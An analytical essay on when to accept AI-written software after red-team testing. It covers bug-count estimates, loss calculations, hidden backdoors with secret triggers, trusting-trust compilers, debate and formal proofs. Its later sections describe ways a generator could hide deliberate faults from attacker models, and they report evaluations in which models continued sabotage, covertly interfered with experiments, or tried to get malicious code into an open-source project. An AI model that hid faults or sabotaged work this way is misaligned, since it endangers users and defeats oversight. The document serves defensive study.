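A simple example shows where the number comes from. If there were 288 issues in total and each model had an independent one-in-six chance of reporting each one, then on average all three models would report 1.3 issues, exactly two would report 20, exactly one would report 100, and none would report the remaining 167. The factor of 2/3 matters with so few samples, because leaving it out would raise the estimate from 167 to 250. In a fuzzing campaign with millions of inputs, the corresponding factor is practically 1.

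Some issues are surely harder to find than others, which tends to make the formula's estimate too low. The formula also doesn't account for faults that no model could ever find. But the Echo data have other problems that mostly push the estimate up, and these are serious enough to make 167 too unreliable to use in any risk calculation.

Most of the reports are unconfirmed. Echo tested 55 findings rated high or critical with automated proof-of-concept attacks, and 42 passed. It did not test findings rated medium or low. The 42 may include duplicates, and Echo says that passing the automated test does not mean the maintainers have confirmed the bug. False alarms are probably concentrated among the 100 issues that only one model reported, because two models are less likely to invent the same bug. The formula squares the number of these single reports, so if 24 of them are false and everything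 else is real, the estimate falls from 167 to 96. Counting one bug as two also inflates the estimate. If ten of the single reports are really five bugs that two models described differently, the estimate falls to 108.

The models are also unequal, but the formula treats them as three draws from one process. Claude Mythos accounted for 25 of the 42 passes, GLM-5.3 for nine and GPT-5.6 Sol for eight. Their strengths differed too. GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven passes on one library, and in another, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two models missed. If one model reported 30% of the real issues and the other two reported 10% each, all independently, the formula would overstate the number of missed issues by about 31%. If the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, their findings overlap even less and the estimate rises, even if little remains to be found.

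Finally, each model ran only once on each package. An issue that only GLM-5.3 reported may be one that the other models can't detect, or one that they would have reported in a second run. Snyk, another security company, ran its own benchmark five times, and 134 of the 158 findings that matched its reference list appeared in all five runs. Findings that didn't match the list were much less stable. PentesterLab describes a test by the company Aikido in which 10 models each made three attempts at 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Pooling a model's three runs substantially improved coverage for most models. Chao's estimate also rests on only three samples, so even if every assumption held, its usual 95% interval would run from about 92 to 302.

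The small overlap is probably real. The consultancy SRLabs tested four models and found that only two of 53 categories of vulnerability turned up in the results of all four. Nobody had validated those findings either, though, and one of the models had examined only one of the two codebases. For the company with the unpacker, this means that a second, different model is likely to find faults the first one missed, but the data aren't enough to estimate how many.

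### Accept, or attack again

Suppose a fault in the unpacker would cost the company $200,000 on average, after accounting for the chance that anybody triggers it. For example, the fault might have a 10% chance of causing $2 million of damage while the program is in use.

The company should estimate the loss itself instead of using the attacker's severity ratings, which tend to be too high. Help Net Security reports that independent scorers or maintainers gave different ratings to 14 of 27 published flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found and rated, and that the model had rated 13 of those 14 too high. Of eight flaws it had rated critical, one kept that rating. The damage depends on where a program runs and what an intruder must already have, and source code rarely contains that information.

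With p = 0.6 and m = 0.1, an unbroken unpacker has a 6.25% chance of being faulty, so the expected loss is 0.0625 × $200,000 = $12,500. For $5,000, the company could run another campaign, with a different model and tools, that would catch half of the remaining faults. If it repairs whatever the campaign finds, it saves half of $12,500, or $6,250, on average. The campaign is worth running because that saving is more than its $5,000 cost.

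If the campaign finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 3.2% and the expected loss to about $6,500. Another campaign that again caught half of the remaining faults would cut the expected loss by about $3,200 but cost $5,000, so the company should stop after this one.

| Campaign | Chance of a fault beforehand | Expected loss | Average saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.25% | $12,500 | $6,250 | $5,000 |
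| Second | 3.2% | $6,450 | $3,230 | $5,000 |
| Third | 1.6% | $3,280 | $1,640 | $5,000 |

In general, a campaign is worth running if r × c × L is greater than its cost, where r is the current chance of a fault, c is the share of remaining faults that the campaign would catch, and L is the loss. In this example, the campaign pays for itself as long as r is above 5%. If the campaign reruns the attacker that just failed, c could be close to zero, because the remaining faults are the ones it missed. A loss of this size would then not justify the cost.

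If a campaign finds a break, that is evidence that the generator handled this task worse than its average. The repaired version therefore starts with a lower p, so the operator cannot just fix the fault and continue down the table.

The result is also sensitive to the calibration. A miss rate of 4% would put the chance of a fault at 2.6%, and the campaign would save only $2,600. At 23%, the chance would be 13.3% and the saving $13,300. Both miss rates are compatible with catching 36 of 40 planted faults. Calibrating on another 360 faults would narrow the range but cost $16,200 at $45 each, over three times as much as the campaign. For a single decision, only the average of the plausible miss rates matters. The range extends much further above 10% than below it, so the uncertainty is a reason to run the campaign. A company that plans to check dozens of programs with the same attacker might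 prefer to pay for the larger calibration.

The comparison should also include the old C program, which stays in use while the testing continues and has its own expected loss. If that loss is $30,000, replacing it with the new unpacker is an improvement even before the extra campaign, and every month of delay costs money. Another alternative is to limit the damage from a fault. If the new unpacker runs in a disposable container that can write only to one folder, a fault might cost $20,000 instead of $200,000. The expected loss would fall from $12,500 to $1,250, a bigger improvement than any of the campaigns offers, and the $5,000 campaign would no longer be worth running.

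### When the loss is a life or cannot be undone

Suppose a hospital wants the same unpacker to install updates on its infusion pumps, where a wrongly unpacked file could kill a patient. If a fault were certain to cause a death, and the hospital counted a death as a $10 million loss, the expected loss would be $625,000. The same rule would justify seven campaigns, as long as each found nothing and had a 50% chance of catching a fault that the earlier ones had missed. They would cost $35,000 and leave roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of a fault.

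The arithmetic is correct, but the hospital could not defend the last number, which relies on a combined miss rate of 0.1/2^7, or about 0.08%. By the 3/n rule, the attackers would have to catch every one of about 3,800 planted faults to demonstrate a miss rate that low. A set of 40 planted faults cannot rule out that 1% of real faults are of a kind that all of the attackers overlook. If so, the chance of a fault would still be at least 0.66%, or about 1 in 150, whether the hospital ran seven campaigns or 70.

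Comparing averages is also a mistake when the worst outcome is unacceptable. A company that makes hundreds of $200,000 decisions can expect its good and bad luck to balance out to some extent, but later good luck can't make up for a patient's death, the publication of medical records or the loss of the only copy of a dataset. In such cases, the hospital should first set the highest probability of harm it will accept and then ask whether the evidence can show that the risk is below that limit. If the limit is one in a million, no affordable number of attacks can provide that evidence, and the patient's safety should not depend on an unbroken result.

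The hospital can still use the unpacker if something else prevents the harm. The pump could reject any update whose files don't match a list signed by the manufacturer, keep the previous version so that staff can restore it, and enforce a maximum dose through a separate circuit that no update can change. Staff could also install the update on one pump not connected to a patient and compare its behaviour with the other pumps' for a week. Each safeguard either makes a fault less likely to reach a patient or makes a permanent loss temporary. The attack budget is then better used on the small program that checks files against the signed list, because a fault there would let a bad update through.

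## When the generator may be hiding a fault

The calculations so far assume the unpacker's remaining faults are accidental. A generator that hides a fault on purpose chooses which fault to write, so a miss rate measured on planted and historical faults no longer applies.

### Faults that somebody chose

Suppose faults in unpackers come in ten equally common kinds, and the attacker catches every fault of nine kinds and none of the tenth. It catches 90% of accidental faults, but none from a generator that always writes the tenth kind. A measured catch rate is an average over the faults in the calibration set, but the relevant figure for deliberate faults is closer to the attacker's lowest catch rate on any kind of fault the generator can write. Even imperfect predictions of what the attacker misses can lower the catch rate. For example, if the generator picks the tenth kind half of the time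 and otherwise picks at random from all ten, the attacker catches 45% of its faults.

A second attacker helps only if it catches the tenth kind of fault, and an operator who has never thought of that kind has no planted examples to test the attacker on. Developers of bug-finding tools rarely measure this. Luo and colleagues, for instance, evaluated Code-Augur only on inadvertent vulnerabilities and left deliberately hidden ones for future research.

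A program that survives the attack can be slightly more likely to hide a deliberate fault than one that hasn't been tested. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million programs hide a deliberate fault and are otherwise sound. The other 999,000 are like those in the previous section, where 64% survived the attack, so 639,360 of them survive. If the attacker catches 10% of the deliberate faults, 900 of those programs survive too. Programs with a deliberate fault made up 0.10% of the original million but make up 0.14% of the survivors, because the attack mostly removed programs with accidental faults.

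The closest published experiment used research projects instead of software. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had one expert carry out ten projects honestly and produce 12 sabotaged versions. Then 25 people with AI assistance audited the projects, spending up to 90 minutes on each. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on both measures, with 73% and 32%. There was suggestive evidence that auditors identified fewer flaws when the saboteur could choose which projects to attack.

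Unlike a research project, the unpacker can be checked against a reference, but this exposes the fault only if the attacker finds an archive that triggers it.

### A trigger nobody can guess

Suppose the unpacker works perfectly unless a certain 64-bit field in the archive holds one secret value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. If the operator tests a trillion archives with random values in that field, the chance of hitting the secret one is

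10^12 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^-8,

or about 5 in 100 million. At a million archives a second, it would take about 290,000 years to try half of the values.

The 3/n bound for random archives still holds, but whoever knows the secret value can make the unpacker fail every time. Accidental bugs rarely depend on a single arbitrary value like this, which is one reason random testing is much better at finding them than at finding deliberate ones.

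An attacker that reads the source code has a better chance. If the code compares the field with a number, the attacker can copy that number into an archive and demonstrate the break. But a program can check for a value without containing it. A login system usually stores a scrambled form of each password, scrambles whatever the user types and compares the two. Someone who reads the system's code and stored data can see that some password will work, but may have no practical way to compute it. Similarly, the attacker might find an unexplained condition in the unpacker but be unable to build an archive that satisfies it.

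The acceptance rule counts only a concrete demonstration as a break, so this attacker's report doesn't qualify. The operator needs another way to handle such reports. One option is to change a copy of the program so that the condition is always true, then see what the code behind it does. A failure that appears only in an altered program is ordinarily a false alarm, but here it should count against the program unless somebody can show that no archive satisfies the condition. If the code behind the condition writes to the startup folder, the operator can refuse the program without knowing the secret value.

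### Refusing code that nobody can explain

A stricter policy is to refuse any code whose purpose nobody can explain. The attacker then only has to point to a line and the generator has to justify it, so the attacker doesn't need to find an input that triggers the fault.

A person should be able to check the explanation without trusting the generator. A real unpacker contains many numbers that look arbitrary but can be checked against the published format, such as the four bytes that open each file's entry in a ZIP archive or a table of 256 values for calculating checksums. A branch that supposedly handles archives from a 1990s program should come with such an archive, and the unpacker should fail on that archive when the branch is removed. If the operator can delete a branch without any test failing and nobody can explain why it was there, it is usually best to leave it out.

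The policy is slow and rejects some sound code. If a person can check the explanations for 200 lines an hour, a program of 16,000 lines takes 80 hours, nearly six times as long as Claude Opus 4.7 took to write the toolkit in Epoch AI's benchmark. The sound code it rejects includes optimisations that work for reasons neither the generator nor the reviewer can state clearly. If deliberate faults are rare, nearly all the code it rejects will be sound. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits their human auditors flagged would involve sabotage.

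The policy also misses some faults. A deliberate fault can look like an ordinary mistake in code with an obvious purpose, without any strange condition. Models are also good at producing plausible reasons for their code, which can fool a reviewing model, as they did in *ImpossibleBench*. The policy works best on a small, easy-to-read program, which the operator can ask the generator for at the start.

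### Faults outside the source

A reviewer who understands every line of the source code may still miss a fault, because the computer runs machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that the compiler can add a fault during that translation.

Thompson, who had helped create the operating system Unix, started with a change to its C compiler. When the compiler recognised the source of the login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password Thompson knew. The source of the login program was still clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change. The C compiler is written in C and compiles its own new versions, so Thompson made it recognise its own source as well and insert both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from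 the source. From then on, the clean source would produce a contaminated compiler, which would produce a contaminated login program.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. His example was the C compiler, but he could have used any program that handles other programs, or a processor's microcode, where such a fault would be even harder to detect.

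For the unpacker, this is a reason never to install a program the generator has already built. The operator should build it from the source the attacker read, on a machine the generator could not change, with a compiler and libraries from elsewhere. The build script needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the code. The operator still has to trust the compiler, but it is one that many other people use and that the generator had no part in.

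The operator can also check the compiler with diverse double-compiling, a method David A. Wheeler developed. The operator compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the builds are repeatable, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. People still have to read that source, because a match doesn't show that the source itself is free of faults.

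AI systems that modify themselves raise a similar problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes coding agents that improve their own tools by practising on a benchmark. The researchers poisoned the benchmark so that it rewarded insecure code. One poisoned benchmark had no effect on one of the systems. When solutions had to include a backdoor to pass, one of two runs of that system produced a tool that added a data-leaking function to every request handler it wrote. The experiment was small and its results were mixed, but it shows that a fault can start in the generator's tools even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

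### One random vector

Some checks give the same assurance whoever produced the work. Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds devised a simple one in the 1970s, which tests whether a claimed product of two square matrices (grids of numbers) is correct.

Suppose a company sends matrices A and B to a stranger's computer, which returns a matrix C and claims that C = AB. If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. Instead, the company can do the following:

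1. Choose a vector r of 10,000 entries by tossing a coin for each one, 0 or 1.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr, and reject C if it differs from A(Br).

Each round takes three products of a matrix and a vector, or 3 × 10^8 multiplications. A correct C always passes. To see what happens to a wrong one, let D = AB − C. At least one entry of D isn't zero, say the entry d in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is then

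d × r_j + (a sum that doesn't involve r_j).

Once the other coins have been tossed, the sum of the other terms is fixed, and at most one of the two values of r_j can make the total zero. The toss for r_j therefore exposes the error with probability at least 1/2.

A small example shows both outcomes. Let

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], so AB = [19 22; 43 50],

and suppose the stranger returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43), and the error goes unnoticed. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51). Of the four possible vectors, two expose the error.

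One round misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, so 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2^-20, which is less than one in a million. For the large matrices, the 20 rounds take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, less than a hundredth of the work of recomputing the product.

The bound holds for every wrong C, including one that a hostile stranger designed to pass. The attacker's 90% catch rate depends on which faults occur, and a dishonest generator can change that. Freivalds' probability depends only on coins that the company tosses after C is fixed, which the stranger cannot influence. The method also handles rare errors well. If one of the 100 million entries is wrong, recomputing 1,000 random entries finds it with probability 1 in 100,000, while a single random vector finds it half of the time.

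An operator might imitate this by choosing the attacker at random after the generator has finished. That would help against a fault that half of the available attackers can find. But nobody has proved that every fault in an unpacker can be found by half of them, and there might be no attacker that can find a well-hidden secret value.

### Program checkers and interactive proofs

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this kind of test into a general notion. Suppose a program P is supposed to compute a function f, and it has just given an answer for input x. A *program checker* for f is a procedure that may run P on other inputs of its choice and must satisfy two conditions, where k is a number the user sets:

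- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^-k.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2^-k, whatever P does on other inputs.

The second condition covers all faulty programs, including those written to deceive the checker. But acceptance applies only to the answer to x. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, a checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for one input, whereas formal verification establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs. The checker therefore has to run every time the program does. If somebody uses a secret trigger that produces a wrong answer, the checker is likely to catch it then.

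A standard example is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Suppose it answers that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the labels of the one it picked, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If G and H really are different, a correct program says yes whenever the checker picked G and no whenever it picked H. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about which one the checker picked, so the program's answers can match the coin only half of the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim survives with probability 1 in about a million. (When the program says the networks are the same, the checker uses further questions to construct a matching of their nodes and verifies it directly.)

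In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* takes the place of the program. The prover may have unlimited computing power and adapt each reply to the conversation so far. The *verifier* has little computing power but can toss coins in private. The proof is *sound against any prover* if the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim is at most some small, stated probability, whatever the false claim and whatever strategy the prover uses. The network test meets this standard because no strategy improves a prover's odds of guessing a coin toss it knows nothing about. Unlike the cryptographic claim in the first section, which covered every adversary within a time limit, soundness against any prover needs no such limit.

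### Why most software has no such check

These checks need an exact definition of the right answer and a way to confirm an answer that is simpler than producing one. They also tend to rely on mathematical structure. Freivalds' test works because an error anywhere in a matrix affects its product with a random vector, and the network test works because shuffling the labels doesn't change the network. Most programs have no such rule relating their behaviour on one input to their behaviour on others. Which functions have efficient checkers is a research question, and another project on Grantome set out to characterise general classes of them.

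A program that packs archives is more practical to check than one that unpacks them. If the company wanted a program that packs folders, it could take one from any generator, because it could unpack every new archive with a program it already trusts and compare the result with the original folder. To check the new unpacker the same way, it would have to run another trusted unpacker on each archive, and the only candidate is the old C program, which the company wanted to retire.

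Even a perfect check of a program's output doesn't show what else the program does. It might multiply matrices correctly and also send a copy of them to a stranger. The company should therefore run the program where it can't reach the network or any other files.

A browser or a payroll system often has no exact definition of correct behaviour, let alone a quick way to check for it. Reviewing such software depends partly on human judgement, and debate is meant to extend what a human judge can assess.

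### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue against each other. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

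Their theoretical argument is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can check only short proofs can settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has such a proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. PSPACE includes deciding who wins many kinds of board game and is probably much larger than NP. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

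*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for code. A reviewing model claims that a function returns a wrong value. The model that wrote the function traces through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the other model quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the program. Unlike the attacker in the loop, the reviewer can win with an argument alone, so it could object to a suspicious condition without knowing what satisfies it.

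The main objection came from tests of debate with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose a large number x is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that x isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false, but has to pick a range that contains a factor to win. The debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. Both sides know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it, because that would require factoring x, which nobody can do in a reasonable time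 if x is large enough.

The unpacker's attacker would be in a similar position if it found the unexplained condition but couldn't construct the archive. The difference is that a generator that planted a secret value can locate the flaw. Barnes later suggested that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct in many fields because the error must be spread thinly over many steps, which is easy to do for primes.

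The original proposal also assumed an honest debater with an unrealistic amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only moderate computing power, even if the dishonest side has far more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge. For software, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which is the strictest form of the policy of refusing unexplained code.

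The 2025 protocol tries to avoid this. The *prover* divides its claim into smaller claims, as before. Its opponent, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until a person can judge what remains. The prover gets a reward only if it named the right direction, and the reward depends on how wrong the estimator was.

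Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false and concludes that the whole argument fails. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimator's 10% is off by only 10 points. If the prover divides that claim the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover can therefore no longer gain much by dividing a claim into parts that nobody can judge.

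An honest prover can count on winning only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

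The second assumption is awkward for software. "This program never does anything forbidden" is true only if the same is true of every part. With ten parts, ρ is 10, and the protocol takes much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is far below the number of parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should supply many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. That makes sense for accidental faults, but overlapping tests can all miss a fault triggered by one secret value. If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. This is the safe choice, but it might reject many sound programs.

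The protection against a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. Even in the best case, the theory predicts that a trained prover answers almost all questions correctly, so it could still give a rare wrong answer about one important program. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) makes this limit explicit. Its safety argument needs four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays about as honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. A company that installs one unpacker on all of its machines can tolerate far fewer errors than a research programme, which may survive a few false results.

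### What current models do

There is some published evidence from 2026 on whether today's models hide faults on their own initiative, mostly from simulations.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April, placed four Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. None of the models started to sabotage the work. When another model had already begun the sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Even if the 297 scenarios were independent, finding no cases in them would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 1%, by the 3/n rule. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than usual.

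Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did find covert changes. In a simulated AI company, models had to run an experiment they might object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with it in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs. Many of those ten intervened without permission but told the team. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce such behaviour and adjusted it to a few of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures don't show how common sabotage is or which model is safest.

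One case involved real software. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The most serious was an attempt by Claude Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer refused to approve. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to solve the challenge it had been set, and AISI can't say how far it believed that its actions were real. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.)

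OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In April, Anthropic listed models that insert vulnerabilities into critical code among the threats it considers, and rated the overall risk very low. By August it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

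None of this measures how often a model hides a fault when a company asks it for an ordinary program. For an office unpacker, it seems reasonable to treat a deliberate fault as much less likely than an accidental one. But that judgement depends on what people know about the generator, and further failed attacks add very little support for it. Running the unpacker in a container helps against both kinds of fault, although it can't stop the unpacker from changing a figure in a spreadsheet it extracts.

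## Adding proofs, and what they leave to attack

For some requirements, the company can ask the generator for a machine-checked proof. Such a proof is equally good evidence whether or not the generator is honest. The requirement that the unpacker never writes outside the chosen folder is a good candidate, because it is short and exact, and a violation could let a stranger run programs on the company's machines.

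### Proving one property

The first step is to write the requirement as an exact statement:

For every archive *a*, folder *d* and initial disk state *s*, every file the unpacker writes while unpacking *a* into *d*, starting from *s*, lies inside *d*.

The starting state matters because the folder may already contain a symbolic link that leads out of it. A file counts as "inside" *d* if you can reach it from *d* by going down through folders without following a link. The text of a path isn't enough to determine this, because an archive can create a link called `photos` that points to the startup folder and then write `photos/run.sh`.

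Next, the generator should write the program in a way that makes the statement easy to prove. Suppose every write goes through one function, which refuses any name that is absolute, contains `..` or involves a symbolic link. The proof then has three parts:

1. The function starts at *d* and goes down one real folder at a time. Each step leads from a place inside *d* to another place inside *d*, so the file it finally writes is inside *d*, however long the name.
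2. No other part of the program writes to the disk.
3. Before the first entry in the archive, the unpacker has written nothing. If everything it has written so far is inside *d*, this is still true after the next entry, because that entry has to use the same function. It is therefore true after every entry, however many there are.

The first and third parts use mathematical induction, which lets a short argument cover every possible archive without running the program.

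The generator writes the proof in the language of a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against the rules but doesn't have to find the proof itself. If the generator omits the case of symbolic links or invents a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models, since a hallucinated step only means the model has to try again.

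A proof's length doesn't stop a machine from checking it either. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the result.

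The operator still has to know what the kernel accepted. A dishonest generator could add "the unpacker is safe" as an axiom, which the kernel takes as true without proof, or prove a slightly different theorem with the same name. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes suitable precautions for another huge proof by Claude. Lean checked the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched the one in Lean's public mathematics library. For the unpacker, the operator should keep the theorem's statement and definitions in a file that the generator can't edit.

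The kernel can have bugs too. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a kernel bug in the summer of 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A proof author trying to cheat can search for such bugs. But people have written versions of Lean's kernel in several programming languages, so the operator can run a proof through two or three of them, and a false proof would have to pass them all.

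### The same property, proved and unbroken

Suppose the generator has hidden a branch that writes to the startup folder when a field in the archive holds one secret value. The attacker may have no practical way to find that value, so its failure to break the code is almost no evidence that the branch is absent.

With the branch in the program, the statement about the folder is false, because it fails for at least one archive. No valid proof of it exists, so the generator can't produce one however well it has disguised the condition, and nobody needs to find the secret value. Like Freivalds' matrix test, the check protects equally well against any producer.

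A proof can justify accepting the unpacker, but the lack of one doesn't show that the unpacker is faulty. It may be sound but too complicated for the generator to prove anything about it. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues describe the advantage of proofs as "sound acceptance, not complete decision". A company that refuses all unproved software will therefore refuse some good software. This is like the policy of refusing code that nobody can explain, except that the explanation is a proof and a machine checks it.

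The proof also doesn't cover most of the unpacker's job. The program could change a figure in a spreadsheet or leave out every tenth file without writing anything outside the folder. A dishonest generator that has to prove one property can hide a fault that violates another, so an attacker is still needed to test the properties that haven't been proved.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Writing a specification for each of a hundred programs would take a long time. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, published a project that used specifications developers had already partly written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

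The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. In each fuzz test, a small program passes a string of bytes to the library. Claude turned the test into a statement about all strings up to a certain length. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

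Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a test hands its input to a library. According to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, the proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has 600,000. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need 3,000 hours to read a typical proof, but Rocq checked all of them mechanically.

The proof attempts also exposed faults that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, needed an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. Fuzzers had little chance of finding it because they mostly try small inputs, which run faster, but a proof has to cover large inputs too. Another fault was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its allotted memory. Claude repaired such faults and then proved the repaired versions, so the guarantee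 doesn't apply to copies of a library that people installed before the repair.

The guarantees have other limits, which Anthropic acknowledges:

- They cover single-threaded programs only, so they don't rule out faults that depend on how two threads interact.
- They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, running on a mathematical model of Linux. Most office computers have other processors, for which the same source code produces different machine instructions.
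- They stop at 64 MB. A fault like the one in the image decoder would have escaped if it had needed slightly more.
- They cover only what the fuzz test calls, and only the named property. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would pass, and so would a library that did nothing at all.

For the unpacker, a proof like this would replace the crash detector. It wouldn't replace the comparison with the old C program.

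### A bug in a verified program

Lean-zip is an implementation of the zlib compression format that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of how much this helped. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to a Claude agent to attack. The agent didn't know that the code had been verified, so it had no reason to give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 malicious files by hand and used several tools that detect memory errors. In nearly 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in Lean-zip's own code, but it found two other faults.

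The more serious one was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, such a sum wraps around to zero at 2^64, so when *n* was 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the result was 23. The runtime then reserved a tiny piece of memory and let the program read far more data into it. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed the size of its compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes was enough to trigger the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

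The other fault was in the part of Lean-zip that reads an archive's headers, about which nobody had proved anything. This parser tried to reserve as much memory as the header specified, without comparing that size with the size of the file, so a tiny archive whose header specified several exabytes crashed the program. The same missing check let the 156-byte file trigger the runtime's overflow. Adding the check would have stopped both attacks, although the overflow would still have threatened other Lean programs.

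The absence of memory errors in the proved code is impressive, because programs that unpack archives have often had them. An earlier test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, had a similar result. Researchers tested it with randomly generated C programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

These cases suggest four places where an attacker should still look.

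**The specification.** The theorem above covers only data that Lean-zip compressed, not a hostile archive made by someone else. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, so it does more than that, but a reader couldn't tell this from the theorem alone.

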